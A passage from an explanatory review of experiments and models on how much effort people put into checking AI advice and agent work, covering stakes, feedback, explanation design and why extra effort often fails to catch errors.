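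That is far less than mutual information predicts. If people are right two times out of three for 5 points, the model predicts that their odds of being right for 95 points should be several hundred thousand to one. Averaging over people who differ widely in how much effort attention takes them could produce some of this gap, but it also appears when Dean and Neligh compare each person with themselves. Of 221 such comparisons, 66 showed a significantly smaller response than the model predicts and 8 a significantly larger one. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) calls the restrictions that mutual information places on how attention responds to incentives "quite strong". The twentyfold drop in the sales-report example is therefore not a realistic forecast of what a manager would do.

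The general theory did better. About 81% of participants showed no significant violation of it, but the test is easy to pass because the theory allows attention to take almost any amount of effort. People who guess at every reward level pass, as do people who always count, and some participants were close to each extreme. The rewards were also small. Only one of each person's 200 questions counted for payment, so the top reward was worth about 19 cents a question.

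Caplin and colleagues reanalyzed five tasks, including the one in this experiment, to test the opposite idea, Sims's fixed attention budget. If the budget can't grow, accuracy should be the same at every reward.

| Task | Rewards compared | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 of the 100 balls one color? | 5 and 95 points | up 8 points |
| Are there more 7-sided or 9-sided shapes? | 1 and 32 points | up 5 points |
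| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | lowest and highest quarter | up 24 points |
| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | 5 and 95 points | up 2 points, not significant |
| How wide is this angle? | lowest and highest quarter | no clear change |

The fixed budget fails on the first three tasks. On the equations, people were already right more than 80% of the time for the smallest reward, so they had little room to improve. With the angles, extra effort is less useful. People can recount dots to make sure, but looking longer at an angle doesn't reveal whether it is 40 or 45 degrees. Similarly, higher stakes can help the manager check an account number, which she can compare digit by digit. They should help her much less in judging whether a sales forecast sounds plausible, unless she also has a way to investigate it.

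### Testing the cut-offs

Dean and Neligh also varied how likely each answer was, and told people the odds. The 54 participants decided whether 47 or 53 balls were red, for $10 each time, with the chance of one answer rising from 50% to 85%. Each person's record at even odds showed how sure they usually became before answering. The theory predicts that once the stated odds alone make people surer than that, they will stop looking and always give the likelier answer.

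Only about 30% of the people who should have stopped looking always gave the likelier answer, compared with between 0% and 13% of those who still had reason to look. The cut-off therefore exists in a weak form, but most people who had reached it carried on looking, or at least sometimes gave the less likely answer. The theory also predicts that people who keep looking will be just as reliable when they give a particular answer as they were at even odds, which corresponds to the constant 3.2% of errors in the accepted reports. This prediction did better, as five of six comparisons showed no significant difference. However, one of the groups contained only eight people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

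The constant error rate also follows from a wider class of effort measures than mutual information, all based on how far a check is expected to move a person's beliefs. The small responses to reward are therefore a reason to distrust the model's exact cut-offs, but not the more general claim that people check until they are sure enough and then stop.

### When advice comes before the checking

People often check an agent's work with help from another program, such as a test suite or a second AI that flags problems. In Boyacı and colleagues' model, a person receives accurate but incomplete information from a machine without any effort on her part, then decides how much more to find out. The machine always improves her overall accuracy, but it can also lead her to make more mistakes of one kind and to work harder.

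Suppose a grant officer knows that 20% of applications deserve funding. If wrongly funding and wrongly rejecting an application each carry a loss of λ, she reads applications only when the share that deserves funding is between 27% and 73%. She therefore rejects them all unread and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose a program removes 60% of the applications, all of them bad. Half of the rest deserve funding, so she reads them and judges 73% correctly. Overall accuracy rises to 89%, but she now has reading to do, and she funds bad applications amounting to about 5% of the original total, where before she funded none. Boyacı and colleagues find that this extra effort arises when people are most short of attention, for instance because they are rushed or multitasking.

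Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that the improvement in decisions is not guaranteed when there are more than two possibilities. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 points if the patient is severely ill (a 10% chance), 1 point if the illness is mild (30%), and −3 points if treatment would do harm (60%). Not treating is worth zero. Without AI, the doctor investigates, and the resulting decisions are worth 0.364 points on average.

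An AI now identifies severe cases perfectly. When it reports one, the doctor treats the patient at once. When it rules one out, the patient has a one-in-three chance of a mild illness and a two-in-three chance of being harmed by treatment. The possible gain is now too small to justify investigating, so the doctor sends the patient home. The mild cases therefore go untreated, and the average value of the decisions falls to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%.

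The doctor is still better off, because she no longer spends 0.244 points of effort on the investigation. Her interests conflict with the patients' as the worker's did with the employer's, except that here the AI's advice is correct and she uses it correctly. The loss comes from skipping an investigation that the patients still needed, though the advice made it unnecessary for the doctor.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of information costs, good advice cannot make the final decision worse on average when there are only two possible truths, such as an output being right or wrong. This holds whatever the decisions and payoffs. But an agent's output can usually be wrong in several ways. If a program reliably catches payments to the wrong account, for example, a manager may stop opening the invoices and miss the smaller overcharges she used to notice while looking for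 the big mistake. Chen and colleagues recommend recording how advice changes people's follow-up checks as well as their final decisions.

In a second example, advice draws attention toward a routine category and away from three important ones, but the loss is much smaller, about 0.6%. Neither example comes from data, and the researchers chose the payoffs to show that harm is possible. They also prove that wherever harmful advice exists, making it gradually more informative can lower the quality of decisions before raising it.

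Some laboratory evidence suggests that timing matters, though the experiment did not involve AI. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023), 156 students guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of its 100 balls matched the jar's color. Students saw four balls for free and could pay to see up to five more. Some saw all the free balls before deciding whether to pay, while others saw only some of them first and knew the rest would come later.

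For a student who has seen three red balls and one blue, buying one or two more can't change the best guess, so buying is only useful if the student buys at least three. A student who has seen two red balls, with two free ones still to come, has equally strong evidence for red, but a single extra ball could change the best guess. When different students faced the two situations, those in the second bought information 54% of the time, against 35% in the first. When the same students faced both, the gap was smaller, 41% against 31%. The extra purchases didn't make their guesses more accurate, as the theory predicts. Holding back part of an AI's evidence until people have looked for themselves might therefore increase checking without improving the result.

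### Where people look, and how suspicious they are

Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators had models of monitoring long before AI agents existed. Christopher Wickens's model uses four factors to predict where people look: salience (how much something stands out), effort (the work of moving the eyes, head or cursor to it), expectancy (how often the person expects something to happen there) and value (how much it matters). In the model's simplest form, the chance of looking at a place rises with a weighted sum of salience, expectancy and value, minus weighted effort.

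Expectancy and value correspond roughly to the believed error rate and the stakes. Salience and effort have nothing to do with risk. A red warning about a harmless formatting problem is easy to see, while a wrong account number looks just like a right one and may be three clicks away. Someone who cares about the payment and suspects a mistake can still read the warning instead. Wickens and colleagues tested the model against pilots' eye movements in flight simulators, and it predicted fairly accurately where they looked. But pilots learn where to expect changes because they see an instrument move many times in one flight, and a manager who never discovers an agent's silent defects can't learn where to expect them.

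*Signal detection theory* separates two things that rational inattention combines: how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and how much suspicion it takes to reject one. The manager's impression of a report is a noisy signal. She should reject the report when that impression is more than β times as likely to come from a wrong report as from a right one, where

β = ((1 − q)/q) × (r/c)

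Suppose wrong reports look worse than right ones by 1.5 standard deviations, on average. The table shows what the formula gives if the user examines every report equally hard.

| Error rate (q) | Cost of accepting a wrong report (c) | β | Wrong reports caught | Right reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300 | 3 | 51% | 7% |
| 10% | $600 | 1.5 | 68% | 15% |
| 1% | $300 | 33 | 6% | 0.1% |

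Doubling the stakes raises the catch rate from 51% to 68% without any extra checking. She is only more suspicious, so she also rejects twice as many good reports. An experimenter who counted only catches might conclude that she had checked more carefully. When errors are rare, as in the last row, she misses nearly all of them, even though she looks as hard as before and makes the best use of what she sees. A low catch rate for rare errors therefore doesn't prove that someone has stopped paying attention.

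In laboratory studies, people generally adjust their threshold in the right direction when the payoffs or the base rate (here, q) change, but not by enough. The studies disagree about whether the shortfall is bigger for payoffs or for base rates. Dean and Neligh found little neglect of base rates, although at the most lopsided odds 11% of participants made choices that clearly ignored what the odds implied. But they told participants the exact odds, which people using an agent are rarely shown.

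Basic signal detection theory treats the quality of the signal as fixed, and one of Dean and Neligh's experiments contradicts this. They offered 28 people a choice between a sure 50 points and a gamble that paid a few points more if 51 balls were red and a few points fewer if 49 were. With so little to gain, many people took the sure points. When 51 balls were red, they chose the gamble 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise, and the share choosing the original gamble when 51 were red rose to 56%. If people had looked no harder than before, an extra option could only have drawn choices away from the gamble. The third option made it worth finding out how many balls were red, and some people who checked found that the gamble was the better choice.

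If this applies to checking, an agent that offers only "approve" or "cancel" gives a manager less reason to look into a problem than one that also lets her fix it easily. Nobody in these experiments was checking an agent's work, so the idea still needs a test.

### Errors that are harder to see

Models that measure attention by mutual information predict that two errors are equally hard to find if they would do the same damage. A sales total that is wrong by a factor of ten, for example, should be no easier to spot than one that is wrong by 2%. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, 23 people judged whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold. The payoff depended only on which side of the threshold the number fell, so the model predicts the same accuracy at every distance from it. Instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each extra ball of distance.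 Dean and Neligh could fit their results better with a measure of attention that makes similar possibilities harder to tell apart and lets people respond less strongly to rewards. The mutual-information model therefore makes plausible errors with serious consequences look much easier for an agent's user to catch than they are.

The theory also assumes that people know how likely an error is. As in the search model, if the manager trusts too much, she can fall below the cut-off and accept everything unread. *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention* (Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner, 2026) extends the model to people who overestimate how accurate their beliefs are, and shows that this distorts how they update those beliefs.

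People may also check less when someone they rely on is less reliable, although they should check more. In an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants decided how closely to examine a grid, knowing that they would also learn from a peer. Participants whose peer had less money at stake should have looked more closely, because the peer had less reason to be careful, but they looked less closely. The paper suggests that they may not have been able to work out in advance how the peer's incentives should affect their own effort. But these participants had also practiced with low rewards themselves, which may have led them to look less closely. If the first explanation is right, telling users that an agent is unreliable may not be enough to make them check it more.

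Finally, the model assumes that a rationally inattentive person never chooses the wrong information to look at. It therefore can't explain the manager who read the invoice lines but never compared the account number. A theory that explained her behavior would have to include the effort of working out which check to make.

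## Do people check more when more is at stake?

In Dean and Neligh's experiments, people counted balls more accurately when a right answer earned them more. They weren't given an answer to rely on, so they had to either look or guess. But someone with an AI's answer can accept it without checking and still be right much of the time.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a person should do the task herself instead of accepting the AI's answer. It is worthwhile if

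(her chance of being right − the AI's chance) × stakes > cost of her effort

where the stakes are the gap between what a right answer and a wrong one bring her. Suppose a manager would get a sales figure right 90% of the time, the AI gets it right 80% of the time, and working it out would take her $10 worth of time. With $50 at stake, she would gain $5 on average, so she should accept the AI's figure. With $500 at stake, she would gain $50 and should do the work. If the AI is right 95% of the time, no stakes are high enough to justify replacing its answer with hers. (She might still gain by comparing the two answers, which the rule leaves out.)

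Higher stakes should therefore change behavior only where effort can improve on the AI's answer.

### A penny or fifty cents

Many experiments had found that people accept wrong AI answers just as often when the AI explains itself. Some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In the earlier experiments, reading the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people little reason to check.

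The experiments tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments, and people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. During the main part of each experiment, participants did not learn whether their answers were right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the stakes for 114 online participants solving mazes of 50 by 50 squares. A right answer earned $0.01 in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the rest also saw its path highlighted on the maze.

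People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned $0.50 rather than $0.01. The estimated difference is 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. This is probably a difference in log-odds, because other estimates from the same series of experiments make sense only on that scale. If so, the higher payment cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5. Someone who accepted half the wrong suggestions for $0.01 would then accept about 28% of them for $0.50, with a plausible range of 19% to 40%.

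Each person solved sixteen mazes and the AI was wrong on four, so the result is based on about two wrong suggestions per person at each bonus level. The same people also saw both bonuses, and fifty cents looks generous next to a penny. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted that contrast because people judge a reward against what they are used to. A group that had seen only the larger bonus might have responded less. Still, a manager also handles jobs with different stakes in a single morning, so this design resembles her situation better than comparing separate groups would.

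The result covers only mazes where the AI was wrong. People who became more suspicious in general, and rejected more correct suggestions too, would produce the same drop. People who gave up and guessed might also produce it, since a random choice among four exits matches a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time.

### When checking takes less effort

If people weigh effort against reward, making checks easier should have the same effect as raising the bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 340 people, half of whom saw the AI's path highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so a person could find the mistake by following the line.

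On the large mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. On the smallest mazes, the path made no difference, as the researchers had predicted, since people can solve a 10-by-10 maze about as quickly as they can follow a line through it. The researchers also expected the path to help on medium mazes, but found no clear effect. People who saw only the suggestion accepted wrong exits more often on medium mazes than on small ones.

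Another 170 people read the path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The directions contained the same information as the highlighting, but people had to trace them square by square. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. This may be why a long agent log helps a reviewer so little. Even when the log contains evidence of a mistake, the reviewer still has to match each entry to the finished work.

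At the other extreme, the researchers turned the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The test was small and exploratory, and noticing a blue line takes no scrutiny. But participants in these experiments earned $4 regardless of accuracy, so people will reject a wrong answer without a financial incentive if the mistake is easy enough to see.

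Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued an easier check. In their study, 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning less for a maze that also came with an explanation. The smaller payment changed after each choice until the participant valued the two options roughly equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. On a medium maze, 19 credits were worth about two cents. Someone who planned to accept the AI's suggested exit without checking it would have had no reason to pay for the path, so these choices suggest that people meant to use it.

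Before the maze studies, the researchers had registered plans for two similar studies of difficulty and explanations, using questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large. They think the harder version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was still too easy, and many participants did say they had skimmed for the answer. That is plausible, but the researchers chose the mazes after failing to find the effect with the Wikipedia passages, which are more like most office work than a maze is.

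### When a wrong answer loses money

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people something they rarely get in these experiments, the option of not answering. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated film. The advice came from a language model that they had picked because it got such questions wrong. (Stronger models answered several of them correctly, so the experiments reveal little about how reliable AI is.)

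In three of the experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer, so anyone less than 50% sure should decline. Other participants answered the same questions with no money at stake. The table shows the groups that had AI advice; the totals also include people who had no advice.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Requests for advice, out of 6 | Right | Declined | Wrong |
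|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: payment explained once (812 people) | no | 5.44 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| | yes | 4.93 | 17% | 2% | 81% |
| Study 3: reminder with every question (843 people) | no | 5.27 | 11% | 2% | 88% |
| | yes | 4.53 | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| Study 4: reminder, and advice shown automatically (853 people) | no | – | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| | yes | – | 14% | 7% | 79% |

People with money at stake asked for advice 9% less often in Study 2 and 14% less often in Study 3, and they gave more right answers in all three experiments. In Studies 3 and 4, people without AI got about 27% right whether or not money was at stake, so the payments didn't help people remember more about the films. The gain among people with AI therefore most likely came from ignoring the advice more often. In Study 2, the payments also raised accuracy without AI, from 28% to 33%, so some of the gain with AI in that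 study may have come from trying harder or looking up the answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people consulted other sources.

Of the AI's eighteen recorded pieces of advice, one was right (a green turtle) and one was half right (a team in white, with the wrong trim). Someone who always copied the advice would have scored between about 6% and 11%, roughly the same as people with AI scored when no money was at stake. When money was at stake, people with AI scored higher, but still much lower than people without AI.

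People with AI rarely declined to answer. With money at stake, they declined 2%, 8% and 7% of the questions in the three experiments, compared with 21%, 41% and 39% for people without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would also weaken the effect of the payments on declining, but they found no significant evidence of this. In Study 3, for example, the payments raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it.

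Under the payment rule, someone who declined every question would have broken even. Over the six questions, the average person with AI lost 36 to 39 cents, and the average person without AI lost 3 to 7 cents.

The confidence ratings from Study 2 suggest that people with AI answered because they overestimated their chance of being right, not because they ignored the stakes. With money at stake, they rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for people without AI. Someone with a 74% chance of being right would gain nearly 5 cents on average by answering, so answering made sense given what they believed.

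Over-trust also made checking look less valuable than it was. A wrong answer left a person 20 cents worse off than a right one. Someone who thought 26% of her answers were wrong would have valued a perfect check at about 5 cents per answer, when it was worth about 16 cents. Raising the stakes therefore has little effect on people who think an error is unlikely.

### Payment combined with feedback

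The largest change comes from an experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which gave 450 online participants seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot on six of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with equal confidence.

For each right answer, 238 of the participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery. They also learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

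| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The top two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and the payments and feedback might have changed who consulted it or on which puzzles. The next two rows include everyone and show a similar improvement.

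People rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. Greater suspicion alone would have led them to reject more of both. In signal-detection terms, their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones rose from about 0.3 standard deviations to about 1.2. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that people examined the AI's answers more closely.

However, people seem to have thought harder about all the puzzles, and may not have been checking the AI in particular. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points on the puzzle with no chatbot and by 15 on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Checking an answer to a short puzzle is nearly the same as solving it, but the user of an agent can rarely check its work by redoing the whole job.

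The experiment also can't show how much of the change came from the money, because feedback may have contributed. Suppose a participant copies the chatbot's first three answers, and the chatbot has an even chance of being wrong each time. There is an 87.5% chance that at least one answer is wrong. If she gets feedback, she learns this and has a reason to check the rest, even without payment. If she doesn't, she may finish all seven puzzles believing that the chatbot is always right. Payment raises the amount she loses by making a mistake, and feedback raises her estimate of how likely a mistake is. Both increase the expected loss from accepting an answer unread, so in either case she should reject more answers.

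Feedback might also make people try harder because they dislike reading that they were wrong, and payment might make them take the feedback more seriously. Separating these effects would require four groups that receive payment alone, feedback alone, both, or neither. Answers to the first puzzle could also isolate the effect of payment, because everyone gives them before getting any feedback, but each person provides only one such answer.

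Even with payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 58% of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research for managers, adds that deferring to an AI can be rational when it is more accurate than the person. That was roughly the case in the control group, where people solved 42% of the puzzles on their own and would have got about 50% right by always copying the chatbot.

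Thinking was a better strategy in the other group, where people solved 64% of the puzzles on their own, 14 percentage points more than they would have by copying. But at $0.20 a puzzle, the difference was worth only about 3 cents per puzzle, plus a better chance in the lottery.

### How strong the response is

In each experiment, people relied less on wrong AI answers when more money was at stake. We would not expect this if they deferred to machines out of fixed habit. It is harder to judge whether they reduced their reliance as much as they should have.

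The maze participants' base pay came to 20 cents a minute. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes, so a perfect check was worth 12.5 cents in the fifty-cent half of the session, or about 38 seconds of base pay. In the penny half, it was worth less than a second. Someone who cared only about money should have accepted every suggestion in the penny half and checked in the fifty-cent half only if it took less than 38 seconds.

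But people cared about more than money, since they rejected wrong exits even in the experiments that paid no bonus. Some said they enjoyed the mazes. Suppose being right was worth 50 cents to a participant apart from any bonus. Raising the bonus fiftyfold, from 1 cent to 50, would then only about double her stakes, from 51 cents to $1. In the search model, doubling the stakes roughly halves the share of errors missed. If she accepts half the wrong exits for a 1-cent bonus, she should accept about a quarter for a 50-cent one, close to the 28% in the earlier illustration.

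The 50 cents is an invented figure, and nobody measured the real one. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether people in the maze experiment responded weakly to a huge increase in stakes or fully to a modest one. Dean and Neligh's results are ambiguous in the same way, since some of their participants presumably wanted to be right whatever the reward.

The largest certain reward in any of these experiments was 50 cents an answer. Personal satisfaction probably matters much less when an $18,000 payment is at stake, so larger sums would give a clearer test. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether larger stakes, or a threat to someone's reputation, would make people more willing to decline.

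None of the main results measures checking directly. Vasconcelos and colleagues counted how often people agreed with wrong suggestions, and Marcoccia and colleagues counted requests for advice and final answers. In the film experiments, nearly all the advice was wrong, so people could have improved their scores by ignoring it without checking it. Only Shaw and Nave's results distinguish closer checking from general distrust of the advice, but their experiment combined payment with feedback. Johnson's experiment with an invented disease also showed that more effort does not guarantee fewer mistakes.

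The effect of pay also depends on what it rewards. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted photographs with an AI's help. They kept the maximum pay the same but turned part of it into a bonus for answering correctly without accepting the AI's answer. People then accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. When the bonus applied to every photograph, however, some people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. Restricting it to photographs on which the AI had low confidence reduced overreliance and improved the results. An employer who rewards people for overruling an agent could have the same problem, because people can overrule it without checking anything.

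All of these experiments used advice tasks in which participants could work out or recall the answer themselves. The experiments that raised the reward for being right also didn't make participants choose which answers to check, since they could spend longer on a fifty-cent maze without having less time for a penny one. The manager with thirty minutes and three jobs has to take time from the spreadsheet to check the payment more carefully, and these experiments did not test whether people divide limited time well.

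## Does the extra effort catch more errors?

In the search model, people who spend more time checking always find more errors. A manager who finds half the errors in ten minutes should find 62% of them in fourteen. In practice, people sometimes spend longer checking when more is at stake but catch no more errors.

### Slower diagnoses that were no better

In Johnson (2025), *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, participants diagnosed an invented disease from X-rays of virtual animals. An animal counted as sick if it had at least two of four symptoms, such as a strongly bent spine. Participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 in a different order with an AI's recommendations. The AI was a real image classifier, and it got 12 of the 40 wrong because these animals held more extreme poses than the ones it was trained on.

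The 24 people in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild. They could earn a bonus of up to £1.50, and needed 60% accuracy to get any of it and 75% to get it all. The 28 people in the high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and that treating a healthy animal caused severe distress. They could earn up to £4.50, but needed 75% accuracy to get any of it and 90% to get it all. Copying the AI throughout gave 70% accuracy, which was enough for part of the low-stakes bonus but none of the high-stakes one, so the high-stakes group had a stronger reason to look for the AI's mistakes.

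Johnson's main measure, *healthy distrust*, is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that a person rejects. Both groups became more accurate overall with the AI's help. But on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong, both did worse than they had alone, and the high-stakes group did the worse of the two. That group also spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI, but the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

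The difference in healthy distrust is barely statistically significant, and healthy distrust was one of four measures on which Johnson compared the groups. The sample was also small, as Johnson acknowledges, so a larger study could easily find no difference. Johnson presents the study mainly as a test of the method.

Johnson also set the stakes once per session, so no participant had both a serious case and a trivial one in the same sitting, and the experiment can't show whether people give the serious case more care. The bonus depended on reaching 75% accuracy overall, so no single diagnosis had its own reward, and participants who had given up on reaching that had no bonus left to work for. It's also odd that the high-stakes group was slower only when the AI was there. If the story and the money had made people more careful in general, they should have slowed down when working alone too.

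In questionnaires afterwards, both groups gave the same median ratings of trust in the AI and of how important it was to be accurate, which raises a similar doubt.

Both groups decided faster with the AI's recommendations than they had alone, though practice may explain some of this, since the round with the AI always came second. Johnson compares only average times, so the results don't show whether people who spent longer on an X-ray were more likely to catch the AI's mistake. Even that comparison wouldn't show how extra time affects a diagnosis, because people probably spend longer on X-rays that confuse them.

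### Pressure on a task people could barely do

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion about pressure. In their first experiment, 85 online workers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong on about half of the reviews.

Forty of the workers received a flat payment. For the other 45, each mistake cost $0.80 of a $2 bonus on eight reviews and $0.10 of a $1 bonus on the other eight. Haduong and Smith measured how often workers who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often workers who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

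On the high-stakes reviews, people made more correct switches than the flat-payment group and resisted bad advice about equally well. On the low-stakes reviews, they resisted bad advice less well than the flat-payment group. Haduong and Smith concluded that pressure leads people to use AI advice more appropriately.

There was little evidence that the extra effort caught more errors. People resisted bad advice better in high-stakes reviews than in low-stakes ones, but only because their resistance in low-stakes reviews had fallen below the level for flat pay. People with a bonus to lose also changed 16% of their answers, compared with 12% in the other group. Switching more often for no good reason leads to more correct switches and more abandoned right answers, which is roughly what happened. Accuracy was 49% with a bonus at risk and 48% without, no better than chance.

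The statistics are also weak. The significant differences had effect sizes of about 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the groups. A difference that small would not be significant with only 85 people, so the tests presumably treated each judgment as if it came from a different person. That makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

In a second experiment, 76 people also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. The advantage in correct switches was no longer significant. People with a bonus to lose were worse at resisting wrong advice than those on flat pay, and the difference was significant on the low-stakes reviews. The highlighting sometimes made little sense, such as when it marked the word "is" as a sign that a review was genuine.

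Haduong and Smith had also expected people to consider the AI's advice for longer under pressure. In the first experiment, people spent an average of 69 seconds on it for high-stakes reviews and 63 for low-stakes ones, but the times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy was about the same on both. So it isn't clear that people put in more effort when the stakes were higher, or that any extra effort helped.

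The bonus may also have given people little reason to try. Three mistakes on the high-stakes reviews were enough to wipe out the $2, and someone who guessed on all eight would make at least three mistakes 86% of the time. Some people admitted afterwards that they had guessed because they couldn't find anything that set the fake reviews apart.

### What people miss in an agent's work

The X-rays and hotel reviews were advice tasks, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people checking a web agent's finished work. After the aquarium task, they tried three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Twelve employees of a large technology company used each summary to judge whether the agent's answers were right.

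| Summary | Wrong answers recognized | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 7.1 minutes |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 12 of 23 | 4.9 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 9.0 minutes |

People with the flowchart took two minutes longer than people with the linked text and recognized fewer wrong answers. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the flowchart also emphasized the agent's process the most, so people may have accepted wrong answers more easily because the process looked reasonable.

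The researchers then built the list of requirements and assumptions into the agent's full log, linking each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used this version for some tasks and the ordinary log for others, this time with the tasks balanced between the two. The results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each version. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, because participants stopped rejecting right answers.

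The new display cut the average time people took to catch an error from 271 seconds to 230. But it also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence in those cases was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log, and was higher than when they caught an error (4.2).

With the new display, people spent 234 seconds on the wrong answers they accepted, almost exactly as long as on the ones they caught. (A soft limit of five minutes per task kept the times close together.)

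Nine of the twelve participants used their time to check things like the arithmetic, where they could easily tell right from wrong, and participants often missed errors elsewhere in the process. An earlier task shows why this is risky. The agent had to list all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe site, and in most of the failed attempts it never scrolled down to the appetizer section. Someone could check every recipe on the resulting list, find nothing wrong, and still not notice that others were missing.

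Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green check marks also contributed to the higher confidence. The researchers wrote the display's entries by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a check mark.

### A month's income for a right answer

The bonuses in these experiments may have been too small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger ones on 1,236 students in Nairobi, without any AI. The students worked on problems that people often get wrong in predictable ways. For a right answer, some could earn $1.30 and others $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

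The larger bonus led people to spend about 40% more time, but it clearly improved their answers on only one kind of problem. The last column of the table shows the accuracy we would expect if the extra time had affected accuracy as it does in the search model.

| Problem | Extra time | Right for $1.30 | Right for $130 | Expected from the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 35% | 38% | 48% | 48% |
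| Chance of illness after a positive test and a similar problem, in percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% | 16% |
| The same kind of problem, in numbers of people | 52% | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| Which cards test a rule? | 30% | 19% | 14% | 24% |
| Which customers might break the drinking-age rule? | 28% | 59% | 62% | 68% |

Only the improvement on the puzzles is statistically significant. Shaw and Nave used the same sort of problem when payment and feedback improved people's answers so much. Someone who doubts the tempting answer can test it with simple arithmetic, so a little more effort helps a lot.

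The model's predictions for the numbers-of-people and drinking-age problems are consistent with the data. Its predictions fail for the other two problems, where the model predicts that the extra time would produce an improvement of about 5 percentage points, but Enke and colleagues can rule out improvements of more than 3 or 4. In a separate test, in which an irrelevant number skews people's estimates, the larger bonus did not reduce the number's influence either.

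In the card problem, participants check a friend's claim that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and participants must turn over only those that could prove the claim false. The right choices are the 8 and the brown card. A common mistake is to turn over the green card, which can't disprove the claim because odd-numbered cards can also be green.

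In the other version, the participant works at a bar and has to find out whether anyone under 18 is drinking alcohol. The cards show beer, soda, 16 and 25. The logic is identical, but most people see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. With the ordinary bonus, this rewording raised the success rate from 19% to 59%. Multiplying the bonus by a hundred had no measurable effect in either version.

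Across all the problems, an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. Enke and colleagues conclude that people mostly lacked "the right way of looking at the problem", which effort alone doesn't supply. They had asked 68 researchers and students to forecast the results, and the forecasters overestimated the effect of the larger bonus, expecting it on average to improve performance by about a quarter.

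### Why extra effort can fail

There are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

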